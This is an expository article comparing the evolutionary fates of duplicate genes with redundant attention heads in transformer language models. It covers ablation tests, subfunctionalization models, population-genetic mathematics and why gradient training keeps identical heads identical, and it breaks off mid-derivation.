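# Duplicate gene fates as a model for redundant attention heads

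## Duplicate genes, attention heads and the terms of the comparison

Gene duplication accidentally leaves a genome with two copies of a gene where it had one. Usually one copy is later lost, but occasionally both survive, and these surviving duplicates are the main source of genes with new functions. Trained transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models, also have redundant parts. Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads, units that carry information from earlier positions in a text to later ones. According to *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026), a textbook-style account, engineers can remove many heads with little loss of performance, while a few are critical, and a head's importance varies with the task. Biologists have a well-developed account of what happens to a spare gene, but whether it also fits a spare head is an open question.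 Stating that question precisely requires some terms from both fields.

### The fates of a duplicate gene

A gene is a stretch of DNA from which a cell makes a product, usually a protein. A gene's expression is how much of the product cells make, in which tissues and at what age. Duplicate genes, or paralogs, are genes in one genome that descend from a single gene by copying. Birchler and Yang (2022), in *The multiple fates of gene duplications*, describe several ways a second copy can arise. Chromosomes sometimes misalign while exchanging segments, which places a copy next to the original. Mobile DNA can carry a gene to a distant place, though it often carries only a fragment. Occasionally the whole genome doubles, as has happened more than once in the ancestry of essentially all flowering plants.

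Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, can illustrate the main fates of duplicate genes. A hypothetical ancestor has a single gene for an oxygen carrier, active both before and after birth, and an accident gives one of its descendants two copies of that gene.

The most likely outcome of gene duplication is gene loss, or nonfunctionalization. A mutation breaks one copy, but the other still makes enough protein, so the animal is unharmed and natural selection does not remove the mutation. Further mutations accumulate until the broken copy is unrecognizable or gone.

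Alternatively, one mutation silences the first copy after birth, and a different mutation silences the second copy before birth. Neither mutation hurts the animal when it happens, but once both have happened, the animal needs both genes. This is called subfunctionalization, where each duplicate has lost a different part of the original function. In *Understanding Functional Evolution in Orthologs and Paralogs*, Perez, Hurm and Liberles (2025) give fetal and adult haemoglobin as a real example of such a split in time. According to the duplication-degeneration-complementation model, random damage alone could cause the split.

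In neofunctionalization, one copy keeps carrying oxygen while the other gains a function the original never had. Perez and colleagues point to the opsins of deep-sea fish, light-sensing proteins whose duplicates became tuned to different light environments. In dosage selection, both copies stay as they are because the animal does better with more of the protein. Perez and colleagues cite *AMY1*, the gene for a starch-digesting enzyme in saliva, as one that can benefit from repeated duplication, and humans carry several copies of it.

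Dosage also explains why it matters whether a gene is duplicated alone or with the whole genome. Haemoglobin combines two kinds of protein chain, encoded by different genes, and an extra copy of one of those genes can upset their proportions. When the whole genome doubles, the proportions stay the same, and the harm comes from losing one copy later. Consistent with this, Birchler and Yang find that genes whose products work in multi-part assemblies tend to stay duplicated after a whole-genome duplication but are scarce among small duplications.

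Other possible fates make it hard to tell from a living genome what has happened to a pair. In hypofunctionalization, both copies produce less protein. If the original gene made 100 units and the body needs 80, two copies that have each declined to 45 still make enough together, but losing either one now does harm, even though both do exactly the same job. In compensatory drift, the total stays steady while each copy's share changes, for example from 50 and 50 to 70 and 30. The copies then look different even though they haven't divided the original gene's functions between them.

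The list omits an intuitive fate, in which a copy survives as a back-up. Birchler and Yang argue that selection could favour a back-up only if the first copy regularly failed to work while remaining in the genome. Similarly, no attention head fails during training unless the training method switches heads off at random. Without such failures, a head that is useful only when another is gone does not directly lower the training loss (the error that training reduces, which for a language model measures how badly it predicts the next token).

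### What an attention head computes

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, a list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector at each position the "residual stream". Every layer reads from this stream and adds its result to it. A layer has several attention heads that work in parallel, followed by a block of simple units called neurons, which processes each position separately. Only the heads move information between positions.

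Write $x_j$ for the vector at position $j$. A head first multiplies it by a matrix of value weights, $W_V$, which determines what the head can pass on. It then takes a weighted average over positions, using numbers $A_{ij}$ that fix how much position $i$ draws on position $j$. These numbers form the attention pattern. The head computes them afresh for each text, by comparing the vectors at the two positions, and for each $i$ they sum to one. Last, a matrix of output weights, $W_O$, turns the average into a vector that the head adds to the stream. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the heads of one layer change the vector at position $i$ to

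$$x_i + \sum_h \sum_j A^h_{ij}\, W^h_O W^h_V\, x_j ,$$

where $h$ runs over the heads. Programmers usually stack the heads' results and multiply them by one large output matrix, but Elhage and colleagues show that this gives the same answer as running each head independently and adding up.

Because head outputs are added together, two heads with the same attention pattern affect the rest of the model only through the sum of their two products, $W^1_O W^1_V + W^2_O W^2_V$. As in compensatory drift between duplicate genes, one head can grow while the other shrinks without changing any prediction, as long as the total stays the same.

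*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* casts some doubt on matching one head to one gene. It describes transformers trained on artificial sequences with several independent hidden factors. The model has to track each factor separately, but the task constrains only the heads' combined contribution, so several heads may share the work of tracking one factor. A gene has a start and an end in the DNA, whereas engineers set a head's boundaries when they design the model, and a function need not stay within them. Heads remain the practical unit because researchers can remove and measure them, but two heads that look like duplicates may be parts of a larger unit.

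### Removing heads

Ablation means replacing a component's output to see what changes. The replacement can be zero, the component's average output, or its output on some other text. Pruning removes components permanently, with or without further training. Both resemble a gene knockout, in which a researcher disables a gene and looks for harm.

A single knockout can fail to distinguish a backup head, which could do a primary head's work but adds nothing while the primary head is active, from a head that never does anything. Ablating either one alone leaves the output unchanged. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that two such heads can be identical in every measurement made one component at a time on the intact model, including their activity and gradients. The difference appears only once the primary head is out, when ablating the backup does damage and ablating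 the other head still does none.

Three terms keep these cases apart:

- A **redundant head** is one whose removal alone barely changes the output because other heads do, or can do, the same work.
- An **idle head** adds almost nothing on the inputs tested and backs up nothing there.
- A **backup head** contributes little to a task until someone ablates a primary head, and then does part of its work, as several heads do in the early language model GPT-2 small.

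The partial recovery of the output, within the same pass through the model, is self-repair.

Even a clear recovery need not mean that a spare has switched on. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place all ablations on one scale, $\lambda$. At $+1$ the ablated component's signal is intact, at 0 the part that separates one answer from the other is gone, and at $-1$ that part is reversed. Zero, average and borrowed outputs land at different points on the scale, and the researcher does not choose which. Ahmad and colleagues tested four language models on judging statements true or false. They found that the contribution of a later component typically followed a straight line,

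$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda ,$$

with a slope $\gamma$ reliably different from zero in 68 of 81 cases. In 52 of those the slope was negative. A component of this kind pulls against the signal all the time, and its contribution rises in proportion as the signal fades. After an ablation it looks like a spare coming to the rescue, yet it held nothing in reserve. Most of this evidence concerns single neurons and similar small units, and the line holds only within the natural range of the signal. It does not dispose of backup heads. It does mean that one ablation, at one unknown dose, cannot establish that a head is one.

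### The question and two differences

Redundant attention heads could diverge, persist or decay during training. They diverge if each comes to do work the other cannot, which corresponds to subfunctionalization or neofunctionalization in duplicate genes. They persist if both still do the same work at the end of training, which might reflect dosage selection or a loss that has not happened yet. They decay if one of them shrinks towards nothing, which corresponds to gene loss. A search for redundant heads in a finished model will miss heads that have fully diverged, because they are no longer redundant, just as a search for interchangeable genes would miss those for fetal and adult haemoglobin.

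Duplicate genes start out identical, or nearly so, whereas the heads of a transformer normally start from separately drawn random weights and may never have had a function in common. An experiment by Calabretta, Nolfi and colleagues (2000), *Duplication of modules facilitates the evolution of functional specialization*, suggests that this difference matters. They evolved small neural networks to steer a simulated robot that picked up objects and dropped them outside an arena. Two modules could compete for control of each motor. In one version, both modules were there from the first generation, with different random weights. In the other, each motor began with a single module, and a mutation could later add an exact copy of it.

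After 1,000 generations the two versions performed equally well. But the copied modules had specialized in all 10 runs, some for finding and grasping and others for carrying and releasing, while the modules with random starts had done so in only 5 of 10. Calabretta and colleagues traced one lineage and found that the first mutations after copying changed only when each copy was in control. This didn't affect behaviour, because both copies still drove the wheel in the same way. A later mutation improved one copy for the situations it had come to handle.

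If this carries over, attention heads should divide labour less tidily than duplicate genes do. There are three reasons for caution. The copied modules were already partly adapted when they were copied, so they differed from the randomly initialised modules in more than starting out identical. Modules could not be deleted, although loss is the most common fate of real duplicate genes. The networks also changed by mutation and selection, as genes do, whereas attention heads are trained by gradient descent.

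Genes and heads also differ in how they change. Genes change through mutation, which occurs regardless of need, and through selection among the members of a population. A head belongs to a single network and has no competing versions to be selected among. Each training step computes the direction that lowers the training loss for every weight, then adjusts all the weights at once. Many training set-ups add weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step unless the gradient counteracts it. A useless gene decays because random mutations accumulate in it. Training causes no such random damage, and weight decay is the closest equivalent, so without it a useless head may stay as it is.

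The two differences also interact. Mutation can change one of two identical genes and not the other, but exact copies of an attention head receive identical updates and so stay identical, a state known as symmetry lock, unless something in training treats them differently.

### Earlier models of duplicated circuits

Luís Seoane's *Fate of Duplicated Neural Structures* (2020) is the work closest in name to this comparison, but it is about brains. The paper, a review with some new results, examines the advantages and disadvantages of having two copies of a circuit that carries out a complex function. It uses these to derive phase diagrams, which map the conditions under which one circuit or two is better and show sharp transitions between them.

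Seoane developed the idea further in 2023, and Wilkinson summarizes the result in *Brain Asymmetry Driven by Task Complexity*. A second copy makes computation more accurate and offers a replacement if the first fails, but it uses energy. In the model, the best design is always either fully duplicated across the two sides of the brain or confined to one side, and a more complex task can change the best design from one to the other. Seoane thinks the result applies to any set of duplicated neural circuits.

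A cost-benefit model of this kind identifies the better arrangement. It does not track how two copies change, so it cannot show whether gradient training would reach that arrangement. Its choice between one circuit and two corresponds to gene loss and persistence, and it omits copies that split the old work or take on new work. The model does not include attention heads. Engineers have also borrowed the biological term. *EIGEN* (2018) uses "duplication" for a step that copies blocks of layers during an automated search for network designs, but this use does not concern what later happens to the copies.

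### What would count as each fate

Biologists have sometimes been too quick to diagnose subfunctionalization, and Birchler (2024), in *When is it subfunctionalization and when is it not?*, sets out strict criteria. The two genes must have divided the original gene's functions, with no way to return to a single copy, and losing either must be harmful. It is safe to conclude that subfunctionalization has occurred if the two genes are active in non-overlapping cell types and deleting either is harmful.

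A difference in expression between duplicate genes does not by itself show that their functions differ. Single genes also vary in expression, often with no consequence, and the expression levels of two duplicates can diverge while their total stays constant. Conversely, an enzyme may come to act on a different substance while its expression stays the same.

The closest equivalent of gene expression for an attention head is where it attends and how strongly it contributes on a given kind of text. Two heads with different attention patterns have therefore not necessarily divided any work between them, and heads that share a pattern may still pass on different information through $W_O W_V$. The table applies the criteria to heads, and every row except the last also requires evidence that the two heads once did the same work.

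| Fate | What one would have to observe in two heads | What could pass for it |
|---|---|---|
| Gene loss (decay) | One head comes to add almost nothing on a wide range of inputs, and ablating it does no harm even when the other head is out | A backup head that looks idle while the primary head is active |
| Subfunctionalization (divergence) | Each head keeps a different part of the old work, on inputs that do not overlap; ablating either does harm; the division survives further training | Different attention patterns with the same effect; two weakened heads that are both needed for strength |
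| Neofunctionalization (divergence) | One head keeps the old work; the other does something that neither did before, and ablating it harms the new function | An old function that earlier tests missed |
| Dosage selection (persistence) | Both heads keep doing the same work on the same inputs, and weakening either raises the training loss | A redundant pair that training has not yet reduced to one |
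| None: no shared past | The heads did different work, or one did nothing, from the earliest point at which anyone measured them | Any of the fates above, if one looks only at the finished model |

For a biologist, the hardest evidence to get is how a duplicate gene pair changes over time. Birchler calls the diagnosis "devilishly difficult" at any one time point, and jokes about waiting 20 million years to see whether the pair lasts. Researchers who train a network can save copies of its weights at successive points in training, called checkpoints, and examine them later.

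In a network, researchers can also check fairly directly for hypofunctionalization, the false positive that worries Birchler most in knockout experiments. They can ablate one head and double the other's output. This should recover much of the loss if the two heads were weakened versions of the same thing, but no amount of amplification will restore the missing part if they had split the work.

It is harder to show that a function is new. Birchler and Yang cite the geneticist Hermann Muller's criterion that a mutation has produced a new function if adding another normal copy of the gene doesn't change the mutation's effect. The equivalent test for an attention head would be to add its version from an early checkpoint to the finished model and see whether the supposedly new function is unaffected. But the surrounding layers will have changed since then, so finding no effect might mean only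 that the old head no longer works there. Muller's criterion is already questionable for genes whose dosage matters, and dosage may matter for most heads because their outputs are added together.

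## Population-genetic theory: when duplicate genes diverge, persist or are lost

### Ohno's dilemma

Most theory about duplicate genes goes back to the geneticist Susumu Ohno's 1970 book *Evolution by Gene Duplication*. A gene with an essential job can hardly change, because almost any change damages it and natural selection removes the damaged versions. Ohno argued that after a duplication, one copy can do the job while the other escapes "the relentless pressure of natural selection" and collects "formerly forbidden mutations" (both quoted in *A direct experimental test of Ohno’s hypothesis*). Occasionally these mutations give the spare copy a useful new function, and selection then preserves both genes.

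According to *Distinguishing Among Evolutionary Models for the Maintenance of Gene Duplicates*, Ohno also recognized that the copies could divide the old functions between them or both keep all of them. The article distinguishes these outcomes from the mechanisms that produce them, which biologists have often failed to do. For example, two copies can each end up with half of the old functions because random mutations disabled the other half, or because selection made each copy better at its half.

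The weak point in Ohno's account is that a copy free to change can also lose its function. *Shining a light on Ohno's dilemma* (Tomanek, 2024) compares mutations to random shots at a DNA sequence, most of which destroy the gene's function. A copy that serves only as a back-up gives its carrier no benefit, so selection does not protect it from these mutations before a rare useful one occurs. Biologists call this problem Ohno's dilemma. In a laboratory test of Ohno's hypothesis, one of two identical genes did quickly stop working.

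We can estimate how quickly a duplicate is lost from the rate $u$ at which disabling mutations hit each gene copy per generation. As long as the other copy works, a disabled copy does no harm, and its frequency in the population changes only by chance (genetic drift). Harmless mutations take over a population at the same rate at which they arise in a single gene copy, because a larger population produces more of them but each has a proportionally smaller chance of taking over. The probability that one of the two copies has been lost after $t$ generations is therefore about $1 - e^{-2ut}$. If $u$ is one in a million, this is 86% after a million generations. *Preservation of Duplicate Genes by Complementary, Degenerative Mutations* (Force, Lynch and colleagues, 1999) puts the average survival time at this mutation rate at a few million generations or less.

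A spare gene copy can gain a new function if a useful mutation arrives before a disabling one. *Evolutionary preservation of redundant duplicated genes* (Krakauer and Nowak, 1999) summarizes Bruce Walsh's 1995 analysis of when this happens. The outcome depends on $\rho$, the number of useful mutations per disabling one, and on $S = 4N_e s$, where $s$ is the advantage a useful mutation confers and $N_e$ is the effective population size, roughly the number of individuals that breed. New genes emerge often only if $\rho$ is much larger than $1/S$. With an effective population of 10,000 and an advantage of 1%, $S$ is 400, so useful mutations would have to be considerably more common than one for every 400 disabling ones. Otherwise most spare copies are silenced, even though selection for the new function is strong.

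All of this assumes that the whole population already carries both copies. Levasseur and Pontarotti (2011), in *The role of duplications in the evolution of genomes highlights the need*, argue that the spread of a duplicate should be treated separately from its later maintenance. A new copy of a single gene starts in one individual, and if it brings no benefit, it spreads only by drift, which is slow. Some duplicates may spread easily but be hard to maintain, and others the reverse. Attention heads have no spreading stage, because engineers put every head into the network before training begins.

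### How damage can preserve both copies

By the late 1990s, Ohno's dilemma had become a problem for the classical theory because far more duplicates had survived than the theory allowed. In the frog *Xenopus laevis*, for example, about half remained after 30 million years. Force and colleagues knew of no convincing evidence that most survivors had gained new functions. They suspected that the theory was wrong to treat a gene as having a single function.

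Many genes are active in several tissues or at several stages of life, and separate stretches of DNA, called regulatory elements, switch them on in each. For instance, mutations near the fruit-fly gene *cut* fall into five groups, each with a different effect on where in the body the gene is active. Force and colleagues define a subfunction as a part of a gene's function that mutation can remove separately. Their duplication-degeneration-complementation model describes what happens when random mutations occur in two copies of a gene with several subfunctions.

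The simplest case has two subfunctions, like activity before and after birth in the haemoglobin example. Each regulatory element breaks at rate $r$. The coding region, the part of the gene that specifies the protein, breaks at rate $c$, and without it the copy is useless. The animal needs only one working version of each subfunction, and selection removes any mutation that destroys the last one. Useful mutations are rare enough to ignore.

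The two copies together have four regulatory elements and two coding regions, so disabling mutations become established at a total rate of $4r + 2c$. If the first such mutation disables a coding region, that copy stops functioning and the outcome is gene loss. The first mutation disables a regulatory element with probability $4r/(4r+2c) = 2r/(2r+c)$.

Say that this first hit removed subfunction 1 from copy A. Copy B is now the only source of subfunction 1, so selection protects both its element for that subfunction and its coding region. Three harmless hits remain possible. Breaking A's coding region (rate $c$) or A's other element (rate $r$) finishes A off. Breaking B's element for subfunction 2 (rate $r$) leaves each copy with one subfunction, and the animal then needs both. The split therefore follows with probability $r/(2r+c)$, and overall

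$$P = \frac{2r}{2r+c}\cdot\frac{r}{2r+c} = \frac{2r^2}{(2r+c)^2}.$$

If $c = r$, this gives 2/9, or 22%. If coding regions never broke ($c = 0$), it would give 50%, because the second hit would be equally likely to land on either copy. A table in the paper confirms that, with two subfunctions, the chance of preservation reaches its maximum of 50% only if every disabling mutation is regulatory. The realistic figure may be much lower. Ward and Durrett (2004), in *Subfunctionalization*, note that regulatory sequences are small compared with genes, and if $r$ is a tenth of $c$, the probability is only 1.4%.

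Genes with more subfunctions do better. The damaged copy can lose several of them and still survive to complete the split, provided that a hit lands on the other copy before the last one is gone. For $z$ subfunctions, Force and colleagues add up the probabilities of all these routes:

$$P = \sum_{i=2}^{z} \frac{zr}{c+zr}\prod_{j=1}^{i-1}\frac{(z-j)\,r}{c+2(z-j)\,r},$$

where the $i$-th hit is the first to strike the second copy. The formula gives the following chances that a pair survives by subfunctionalization.

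| Rate per regulatory element | 2 subfunctions | 3 subfunctions | 5 subfunctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the coding rate | 1.4% | 3.6% | 9% |
| Three tenths of the coding rate | 7% | 15% | 30% |
| Equal to the coding rate | 22% | 40% | 61% |
| Coding region never breaks | 50% | 75% | 94% |

The model thus depends on what share of disabling mutations are regulatory, which biologists would have to measure. Even for a gene with very many subfunctions, this share must reach about 70% before half of the duplicate pairs survive. Force and colleagues accept that if the true share is too low, the model fails as a major explanation of why duplicates persist.

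They also calculated how long a split takes. If each element breaks once in ten million years on average, pairs that do split take about 12.5 million years when the gene has two subfunctions, and four million or less when it has more than five. In the latter case, the two copies typically still share over half of their subfunctions when they split. Later mutations remove each shared subfunction from one copy or the other, with a half-life of about 3.5 million years at the same rate. Two genes can therefore stay partly redundant for a long time, even though each is kept for the subfunctions the other has lost and not as a back-up.

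Zebrafish provide a possible example. They have two copies of the gene *En1*, while mice and chickens have one. One zebrafish copy is active in the buds of the pectoral fins, the other in certain neurons of the hindbrain and spinal cord. The single gene in mice and chickens is active in both the limb buds and those neurons, which suggests that the ancestral gene did both jobs and each zebrafish copy lost one, rather than gaining a new function. Force and colleagues regard this as consistent with their model but would want to identify the regulatory elements before calling it proof.

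Another prediction is that each successive doubling of the genome should preserve fewer gene pairs, because a gene that has already shed half its subfunctions has fewer left to divide. The *Hox* genes, which lay out the body from head to tail, fit this prediction. Force and colleagues count 79% of pairs surviving the first doubling in the vertebrate lineage, 64% surviving the second, and 29% surviving the third, which occurred in fish. The third doubling was the most recent, so its pairs had the least time to disappear.

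Force and colleagues use "subfunctionalization" more broadly than its strict sense. They include a quantitative version, in which mutations weaken the same subfunction in both copies until the two together produce only just enough. Birchler wants to keep this case separate, as hypofunctionalization, because neither gene does anything that the other doesn't.

A more serious obstacle to applying the model to attention heads is that it runs on random damage, which gradient training does not cause.

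### Population size

The formula for two subfunctions treats the population as a single line of descent. Ward and Durrett found that this works when the population size times the mutation rate is small. Beyond that, the probability of subfunctionalization falls exponentially as the population grows.

Their equations for two copies side by side on a chromosome show why. If the copies have split the gene's functions, the animal needs two coding regions and two regulatory elements, so fatal mutations occur at a rate of $2c + 2r$, where $c$ is the rate per coding region and $r$ the rate per regulatory element. If only one copy works, the animal needs one coding region and two regulatory elements, and the rate is $c + 2r$. A lineage with a split pair therefore loses slightly more offspring in every generation. Drift outweighs this difference in a small population, but in a large one selection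 acts on it, and the version with a single working gene nearly always takes over.

When the copies sit on different chromosomes, the mathematics is harder, but simulations show the same exponential decline. Ward and Durrett used an artificially high mutation rate to save computing time, so humans correspond to a simulated population of about 1,000 and fruit flies to one of about 100,000. A sizeable share of pairs still split the original gene's functions at the human population size, but practically none do at the fruit-fly size.

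The effect does not always go in this direction. After a whole-genome duplication, selection at first opposes changes to either copy, because they would upset the proportions between proteins that work together. *Dosage balance acts as a time-dependent selective barrier to subfunctionalization* adds this selection to the simulation for six population sizes. Pairs take longer to begin splitting in larger populations, and in the largest they had not begun after 2,000 generations. But larger populations eventually end up with more split pairs than small ones.

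### Models that need useful mutations

Neofunctionalization in Ohno's sense requires useful mutations to be common enough, or the population large enough, to satisfy Walsh's condition. It also requires that gaining the new function makes a copy lose an essential old one, which the unchanged copy must then provide. If the changed copy keeps the old function, selection preserves that copy, but the other is as expendable as before.

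How demanding this is depends on what counts as a new function. Levasseur and Pontarotti distinguish a radical change in what a protein does from "micro-neofunctionalization", a change in which substances it binds or how strongly. Micro-neofunctionalization probably produced many smell-receptor genes. They add that a mutation may be neutral when it arises and become useful only in a later environment, so a copy can drift into a new function without selection at the start.

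Another model supposes that the ancestral gene was already doing two jobs and doing neither very well. Improving its protein for one job makes it worse at the other, which is called adaptive conflict. After duplication, each copy can improve at one job without regard to the other. The result looks like subfunctionalization, but *Strong evidence for the adaptive walk model of gene evolution in Drosophila* stresses that beneficial mutations divide the old gene's jobs here, whereas harmful ones do so in the model of Force and colleagues. Escape from adaptive conflict therefore requires a trade-off and mutations that can improve each side of it. Unlike that model, it also predicts that each copy should end up better at its remaining job than the ancestor was. Li, Majic and Westmann (2026), in *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory*, report that most of the support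 comes from experiments that reconstruct ancestral genes.

This model may be the closest to gradient training, which also works by improvement. An attention head can face a similar trade-off. Its attention weights at each position sum to one, so if two jobs require attention to different earlier tokens, more weight on the tokens for one job leaves less for the other. A second head with the same starting function would remove the conflict.

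Under escape from adaptive conflict, the new copy is still exposed to disabling mutations until the first improvement occurs. The innovation-amplification-divergence model avoids this problem because extra copies are useful from the start. *Amplicon Remodeling and Genomic Mutations Drive Population Dynamics after Segmental Amplification* describes a protein with a weak side activity that doesn't matter until circumstances change and the organism needs it. More copies of the gene provide more of this activity, so selection favours duplication at once. Once two copies lie in a row, further copying is easy, and their number rises until the burden of copying neighbouring genes with them outweighs the benefit. With many copies present, a mutation that improves the side activity is more likely to occur in one of them. Once a good enough version exists, the array shrinks to two specialised genes.

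Uppsala University's *Evolution of new genes in the laboratory in real time* (2012) describes bacteria that followed this path. They carried a gene that could help make either of two amino acids, histidine and tryptophan, both missing from the growth medium. The gene multiplied to as many as 20 copies. Mutations then made some copies better at one reaction and some at the other, all within a few thousand generations, or about a year. Some copies improved at both, so needing two functions does not always lead to two specialists.

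The old function also has to remain useful. Levasseur and Pontarotti recount experiments on bacteria with a damaged, barely working gene for living on lactose. Extra copies of the gene let the bacteria grow slowly and made a repairing mutation more likely. Once a repaired copy appeared, the damaged copies no longer served any purpose, so it displaced them and left a single improved gene.

Krakauer and Nowak consider dosage selection the one case without theoretical difficulties, because selection for more gene product spreads the extra copies and then removes any mutation that disables them. Their examples are the many copies of the genes for ribosomal RNA, a component of the machinery that builds proteins, and the thousands of mitochondrial genomes in some cells. Selection maintains the copies only while the extra product is beneficial, so if the need for it falls, one copy becomes expendable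 again.

Dosage selection can combine with the other mechanisms. Animals and plants usually carry two copies of each gene, one from each parent, so a duplicated pair gives them four. In an example by Force and colleagues, one of a gene's subfunctions needs three of the four copies to work, while the others need only one or two. The need for three copies keeps both genes in the genome (dosage selection), while random damage divides the other subfunctions between them (subfunctionalization).

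### Subfunctionalization as a stage on the way to new functions

A pair of duplicate genes that has split its work is safe from gene loss, and each gene can keep changing. *Subfunctionalization of duplicated genes as a transition state to neofunctionalization* (Rastogi and Liberles, 2005) used a computer model to test whether such pairs later gain new functions. The model used ten simplified proteins, each a chain of 64 amino acids that folds into a cube. Each protein was designed to bind two molecules, at neighbouring and slightly overlapping sites, but not a third. Each of 1,000 cells received two copies of the gene. A cell died if it could no longer bind the first two molecules, and a cell that came to bind the third was 5% more likely to leave descendants. In every generation, 10% of the genes went silent at random.

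Rastogi and Liberles ran one version in which the two copies could share the work of binding the first two molecules, and another in which a single copy had to bind both, so subfunctionalization was impossible. These are the average numbers of cells in each state after 200 generations. The remaining cells, about 50 in each version, had died.

| State of the cell | Splitting possible | Splitting impossible |
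|---|---|---|
| One copy lost, no new function | 275 | 370 |
| Old functions split, no new function | 13 | – |
| Old functions split and new function gained | 84 | – |
| New function gained without a split | 510 | 552 |
| Both copies still redundant | 71 | 30 |

Subfunctionalization alone was never common. But allowing it reduced gene loss and raised the total number of cells with the new function from 552 to 594, although the versions with and without it had been level at generation 20. Among cells that had split the old functions, the share that also had the new one rose from about a fifth at generation 20 to 87% at generation 200. Rastogi and Liberles argue that this happens because a copy relieved of one binding function no longer has to preserve that site, which can then change until it binds something else.

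The table records each cell's state but not its history, so in some cells the new function may have come before the split. Some cells with the new function had not kept both genes. The set-up also favored new functions, because a rewarded one was available from the start and each gene underwent about one mutation per generation. If no new function had been reachable, divergence would presumably have ended with the split.

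MacCarthy and Bergman (2007), in *The limits of subfunctionalization*, reached a similar result by simulating gene regulation. Subfunctionalization of regulatory elements peaked and then declined significantly, while new regulatory interactions kept accumulating until they affected most genes. This happened even though selection only preserved the existing state and did not reward novelty. A biologist who examines a duplicate pair late in its history may therefore find neofunctionalization even though subfunctionalization kept both copies from being lost.

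### When two copies can go on doing the same work

In the simulation by Rastogi and Liberles, redundancy declined steadily, and selection did not stop it. Krakauer and Nowak ask under what conditions redundancy could last indefinitely, drawing in particular on a 1997 model by Nowak and other colleagues. When two genes do the same job and either is enough, selection eliminates the one with the higher rate of disabling mutations. If the rates are equal, drift eventually silences one or the other, so redundancy between perfectly matched copies cannot last.

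Selection can preserve both duplicates if the gene that does the job slightly less well is also disabled by mutation less often, because its reliability makes up for its poorer performance. Krakauer and Nowak suggest that this could happen if a duplicate lands in a part of a chromosome where genes are less active, provided that lower activity also means fewer mutations.

Redundancy can also last as a side effect. Suppose gene A has one function, and gene B has a different function but can also perform A's, though less well. B stays in the genome because of its own function. Its ability to replace A persists if mutations remove that ability less often than they disable A. An attention head could become a backup in much the same way, surviving because of its usual work on other text.

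A third possibility involves failures that aren't inherited. Let $d$ be the probability that a gene's product fails during an individual's life, although the gene itself is sound. Each gene then covers for the other's failures, and selection preserves both if mutation disables each gene less often than its partner fails. For $n$ copies with equal rates the condition is

$$n < 1 + \frac{\ln u}{\ln d}, \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad d^{\,n-1} > u.$$

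If a gene has $n$ copies and each copy's product fails independently with probability $d$ per lifetime, the last copy matters only when all the others fail, which has probability $d^{\,n-1}$. Selection can maintain that copy only if this probability exceeds the rate $u$ at which mutation disables it. With $d = 10^{-2}$ and $u = 10^{-6}$, selection can maintain three copies but not four. A training run in which heads never fail corresponds to $d = 0$, where even a second copy has no value as insurance.

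Krakauer and Nowak cite a model by Andreas Wagner in which redundancy can increase only if the effective population size times the mutation rate is greater than one. In smaller populations, drift silences the spare copy. Selection in this model favors a spare only because parents without one lose some offspring, and in a small population that effect is too weak to counter drift.

All of these models assume that a nonfunctional copy does not harm the functional one. *Evolution of a New Function by Degenerative Mutation in Cephalochordate Steroid Receptors* identifies this assumption in all the major duplication models of its time. The assumption fails when the products of the two genes join together, because one faulty part can then disrupt the whole complex. Li and colleagues cite an experiment on a protein made of four units, in which about 6% of harmful mutations also disrupted the product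 of the second copy. Selection against such mutations slows the decay of the pair, but can't stop it if other mutations switch the copy off completely, because a gene that makes no product can't disrupt the complex.

The layout of DNA may preserve redundancy without selection for it. Force and colleagues imagine a gene with three regulatory elements, the middle one made up entirely of binding sites that the outer two also need. If one copy of the gene loses the first outer element and the other copy loses the second, each must keep its remaining outer element. Neither copy can then lose the middle element, so both stay active in the same place indefinitely. Krakauer and Nowak considered shared elements that mutation can destroy separately, and concluded that these only prolong redundancy.

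Krakauer and Nowak write in their abstract that lasting redundancy requires some form of symmetry-breaking "in all cases", but in their conclusion they write "almost all models". The weaker wording is safer, because both dosage selection and insurance against failure can preserve identical copies. For insurance, two genes with the same $u$ and the same $d$ meet the condition whenever $u$ is less than $d$, since the inequality compares two kinds of error rather than the two copies. The copies do need to differ in the narrower case Ohno's dilemma describes, where one copy is enough, extra product has no benefit and nothing fails except by mutation.

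### The variables that decide a duplicate's fate

*Population-genetic models of the fates of duplicate genes* (2003) attributes a duplicate's fate to an often subtle interplay of population size, mutation rate and selection. Beyond the general risk of gene loss, there is no single most likely fate in theory for all duplicates. A change in one variable can help one route to survival and block another. For example, a larger population makes useful mutations easier to exploit but suppresses splits in function that arise from damaging mutations alone.

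Most of the mathematics depends on population size and the mix of mutations, which have no counterparts in a neural network. The variables that describe what the genes do are easier to translate.

| Variable | Effect on duplicate genes | Nearest counterpart for attention heads |
|---|---|---|
| Useful mutations per disabling mutation | More favour neofunctionalization; fewer favour gene loss | None; training computes each update to lower the training loss |
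| Population size | Large populations favour neofunctionalization; small ones favour subfunctionalization by damage, unless dosage balance intervenes | None; training changes a single network |
| Number of separable subfunctions | More subfunctions make a split likelier | The number of distinct jobs that one head does |
| Conflict between functions | Conflict lets selection drive a split | Jobs that require a head to attend to different positions at once |
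| Value of extra product | A lasting benefit preserves both copies through dosage selection | Whether a larger combined output lowers the training loss |
| Failures other than mutation | Frequent failures make a spare worth keeping | Training methods that switch heads off at random |
| Harm from a defective copy | Harm slows gene loss but does not prevent silencing | Interference from a faulty head, whose output enters the same residual stream |

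## Learning theory: what gradient training does to redundant heads

### Why exact copies stay identical

The formula for an attention layer shows why training cannot separate exact copies of a head.

Besides its value and output weights, $W_V$ and $W_O$, each head has query and key weights, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, which determine where it attends. The head scores each pair of positions by $(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)$, and a function called softmax turns the scores for position $i$ into the attention weights $A_{ij}$.

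Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ stand for all the weights of two heads in the same layer, and let $L(\theta_1,\theta_2)$ be the training loss with the rest of the model held fixed. The layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so swapping the two heads changes nothing and $L(a,b)=L(b,a)$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $a$ gives $\partial_1 L(a,b)=\partial_2 L(b,a)$, and setting $b=a$ gives

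$$\partial_1 L(a,a)=\partial_2 L(a,a).$$

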